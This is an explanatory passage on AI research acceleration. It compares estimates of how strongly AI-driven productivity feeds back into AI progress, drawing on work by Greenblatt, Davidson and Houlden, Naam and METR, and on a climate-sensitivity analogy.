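Because research also needs chips for experiments, a fourfold uplift in staff productivity raises research effort less than fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt worked through the difference in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). Under his strict definition, the uplift is fourfold if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having staff who, without AI, got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. A looser question, such as how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, can produce a far higher figure.

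Greenblatt then converts the strict measure into progress with his formula, in which research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55. He assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and training compute for the rest. The table shows what his method gives for several uplifts.

| Uplift (strict definition) | Speed of algorithmic research | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's own estimate in April) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
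| 4 | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

These are the speeds before faster research uses up the easier ideas. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

In April Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt was very sceptical, since his own estimate was about 5-fold. If METR is right that the pace had doubled by October, when staff were claiming a 12-fold uplift, the evidence favours Greenblatt's lower figure.

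The same conversion lowers the estimate of loop strength. The next table spreads each uplift over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 and combines it with three of the earlier estimates of the return to research.

| Uplift over 16 points | Return of 0.7 | Return of 1 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, counted fully as research effort | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Fourfold, converted with Greenblatt's exponent | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
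| 1.55-fold, converted with Greenblatt's exponent | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Only the highest combined estimate in the table passes the threshold. But the estimates differ by a factor of 17, and each is an average since early 2025, so the loop could be stronger now than most of them suggest.

### The same formula in climate science

Climate scientists have worked with the expression 1/(1 − strength) for decades. If carbon dioxide in the air doubles and nothing else changes, the planet warms by about 1.2°C. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. If these feedbacks turn each degree of warming into a further f degrees, the total is

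warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used a feedback of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13. This gives a central estimate of 3.4°C for climate sensitivity, and moving the feedback one standard deviation either way gives a range of 2.5 to 5.5°C.

The range is lopsided because the formula gets steeper as f approaches 1. Lowering f by 0.13 reduces the warming by 0.9°C, while raising it by 0.13 adds 2°C. The AI loop behaves the same way. A strength of 0.56 ± 0.13 would multiply the pace of progress by 1.8 to 3.3, and nobody knows the strength of the AI loop nearly that precisely.

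Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) later narrowed the climate range in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* by combining three kinds of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates such as the last ice age. Each kind has its own weakness. For example, air pollution has hidden part of the recent warming but had no effect on the ice age. The team looked for values that fit all three, and estimated a two-thirds chance that doubling atmospheric CO2 would cause between 2.6 and 3.9°C of warming.

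AI researchers could similarly combine estimates of the separate links, the overall pace of progress, and experiments that vary labour and compute. If three such estimates each had an error of 0.3 and the errors were independent, averaging them would reduce the error to about 0.17. The errors are currently far from independent because the estimates reuse the same few capability indices and staff surveys. Averaging won't correct an error they all share, such as an uplift figure that is too high.

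The formula fails when the feedback reaches 1, because each round of warming is then as large as the one before and the total is infinite. At 1.1 the formula gives 12°C of cooling, which is absurd. The formula treats f as a constant, but real feedbacks change as the planet warms. Melting ice, for example, stops adding warmth once the ice has gone.

An AI loop with a strength above 1 would likewise have no steady pace for the formula to calculate. Progress would accelerate until something weakened the loop, so a forecaster has to calculate it step by step.

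### Simulating a loop above the threshold

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated such a loop. Their simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, providing 900 times the labour. Computing power stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks.

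The simulation depends mainly on three uncertain numbers:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- Loop strength is then between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become a million to ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of efficiency lowers the loop strength by a fixed amount, until the strength reaches zero at the limit. After running the model many times with different values, they put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten at about 20%. They do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI. They also warn against trusting the exact numbers, especially the distance to the limits.

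A "year" here means a year of overall progress at the recent pace, and they assume software supplied half of that progress. Making three years of progress in one year through software alone therefore requires software to improve, on average, at six times its recent speed.

The initial jump matters more than the acceleration after it. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every 3 months, so an eightfold jump cuts the doubling time to 11 days. In their equations, with a loop strength of 1.2 and room for a ten-billion-fold improvement, the doubling time then falls only to about 10 days before it lengthens again. A twofold jump would leave software improving at a third of the required speed, and such mild acceleration could not make up the difference.

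Their evidence for the jump is weak. In one survey, five researchers guessed that such an AI workforce would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this into a tenfold gain for software.

### Why Naam thinks the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here. He still expects very fast progress compared with other technologies, and superhuman AI in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics.

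Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. They had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview reached that rate on three-hour tasks in METR's benchmark. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for this difference to explain fully.

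Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a sequel from October, that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens caused the increase in experiments, 1% more tokens led to only about 0.1% more experiments. This ratio is a poor measure of the loop, though, because a shortage of chips also limits experiments and better-chosen experiments are worth more.

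Part of the disagreement with Davidson and Houlden is about timing. Naam starts from the loop as it works today, while they assume that AI has already replaced the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to connect the two stages. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by γ, which measures how many extra AI researchers one more ECI point is worth. Older estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. With a return to research of 1, the loop strengthens as AI takes up more of the budget:

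| Share of research spending on running AI researchers | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1–0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5–1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0–2.0 |

Naam's figure matches a laboratory that spends 10% of its research budget on AI researchers, while Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 requires that share to be above 60%. Both estimates could be right, but for different stages. However, a laboratory that must keep spending half its budget on experiments would at best just reach the threshold, unless the return to research is above 1.

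The other part of the disagreement would remain even after full automation. Naam argues that each added agent helps less on hard problems, and that the gain may grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents. He criticises an earlier Forethought model in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and a model by Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

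Davidson and Houlden's simulation is much more cautious than either. In it, 900 times the labour makes research eight times as fast, so each doubling of labour raises the speed by only 24%. The gain would be even smaller if returns were logarithmic. Going from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to 900,000 would then only double a company's research speed, which is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range and too slow for three years of progress in one year.

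The size of the jump depends largely on whether AI progress comes from solving a few hard problems or many separate ones. Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, and his evidence of weak returns is about harder problems. A laboratory can give a thousand agents a thousand different inefficiencies to fix, and nothing in his evidence suggests that they would interfere with one another. But if further progress needs another advance as deep as the Transformer, adding agents may help much less.

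METR's findings at Anthropic came after Naam's first article and make his estimate look low. In METR's central estimate, Anthropic progresses at twice its old pace, and without AI it would progress at 1.2 times its old pace. If the pace has settled, the loop strength is about 0.4. At the low end of METR's range, if AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration, the loop strength is about 0.18, which agrees with Naam's estimate. A sudden jump in uplift could also speed up research for a while even if the loop is weak.

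Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that one of Naam's arguments in September was that there was no sign of acceleration. That argument no longer holds for Anthropic. The article also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's finding that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. This is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but Davidson and Houlden also assume that they are.

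### How earlier forecasts have fared

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) how likely growth in effective compute was to triple in pace. Effective compute combines physical computing power with better algorithms. A tripling meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

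The two groups mostly agreed about which evidence would change their minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. If AI matched people on day-long tasks, neither group's forecast would change much, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027. The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' medians were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%.

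The doubled pace at Anthropic makes a tripling easier to imagine, but it does not settle the question. If the pace rose steadily from twice the old rate at the start of 2027 to four times at the end of 2028, it would average three times the old rate and just meet the threshold. However, Anthropic is one company, and METR compared its pace with 2024 and 2025 rather than with the period in the question. The medians are also imprecise, because there were only 18 forecasters and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

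Individual forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, which barely reaches the bottom of METR's range. He based this on the gain in engineering speed, which he put at 1.4 times at the start of the year and later at 1.6 times, in *My picture of the present in AI*. By the method in the table above, gains of that size make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Either the uplift rose steeply after the spring, or the method leaves something out. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi.

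The accuracy of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years, depends on the measure. thezvi thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam thinks reality is well behind it, because in the scenario AI succeeds at 80% of 11-hour tasks by July 2026, and those tasks are about 44 times as long as the ones in OpenAI's records. A forecast can be right about the pace of a benchmark index and wrong about reliability on daily research work.

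Some forecasts can be checked soon. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's records of how much Claude contributes to research. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic's published chart, which Naam reproduces, shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none of them entirely alone.
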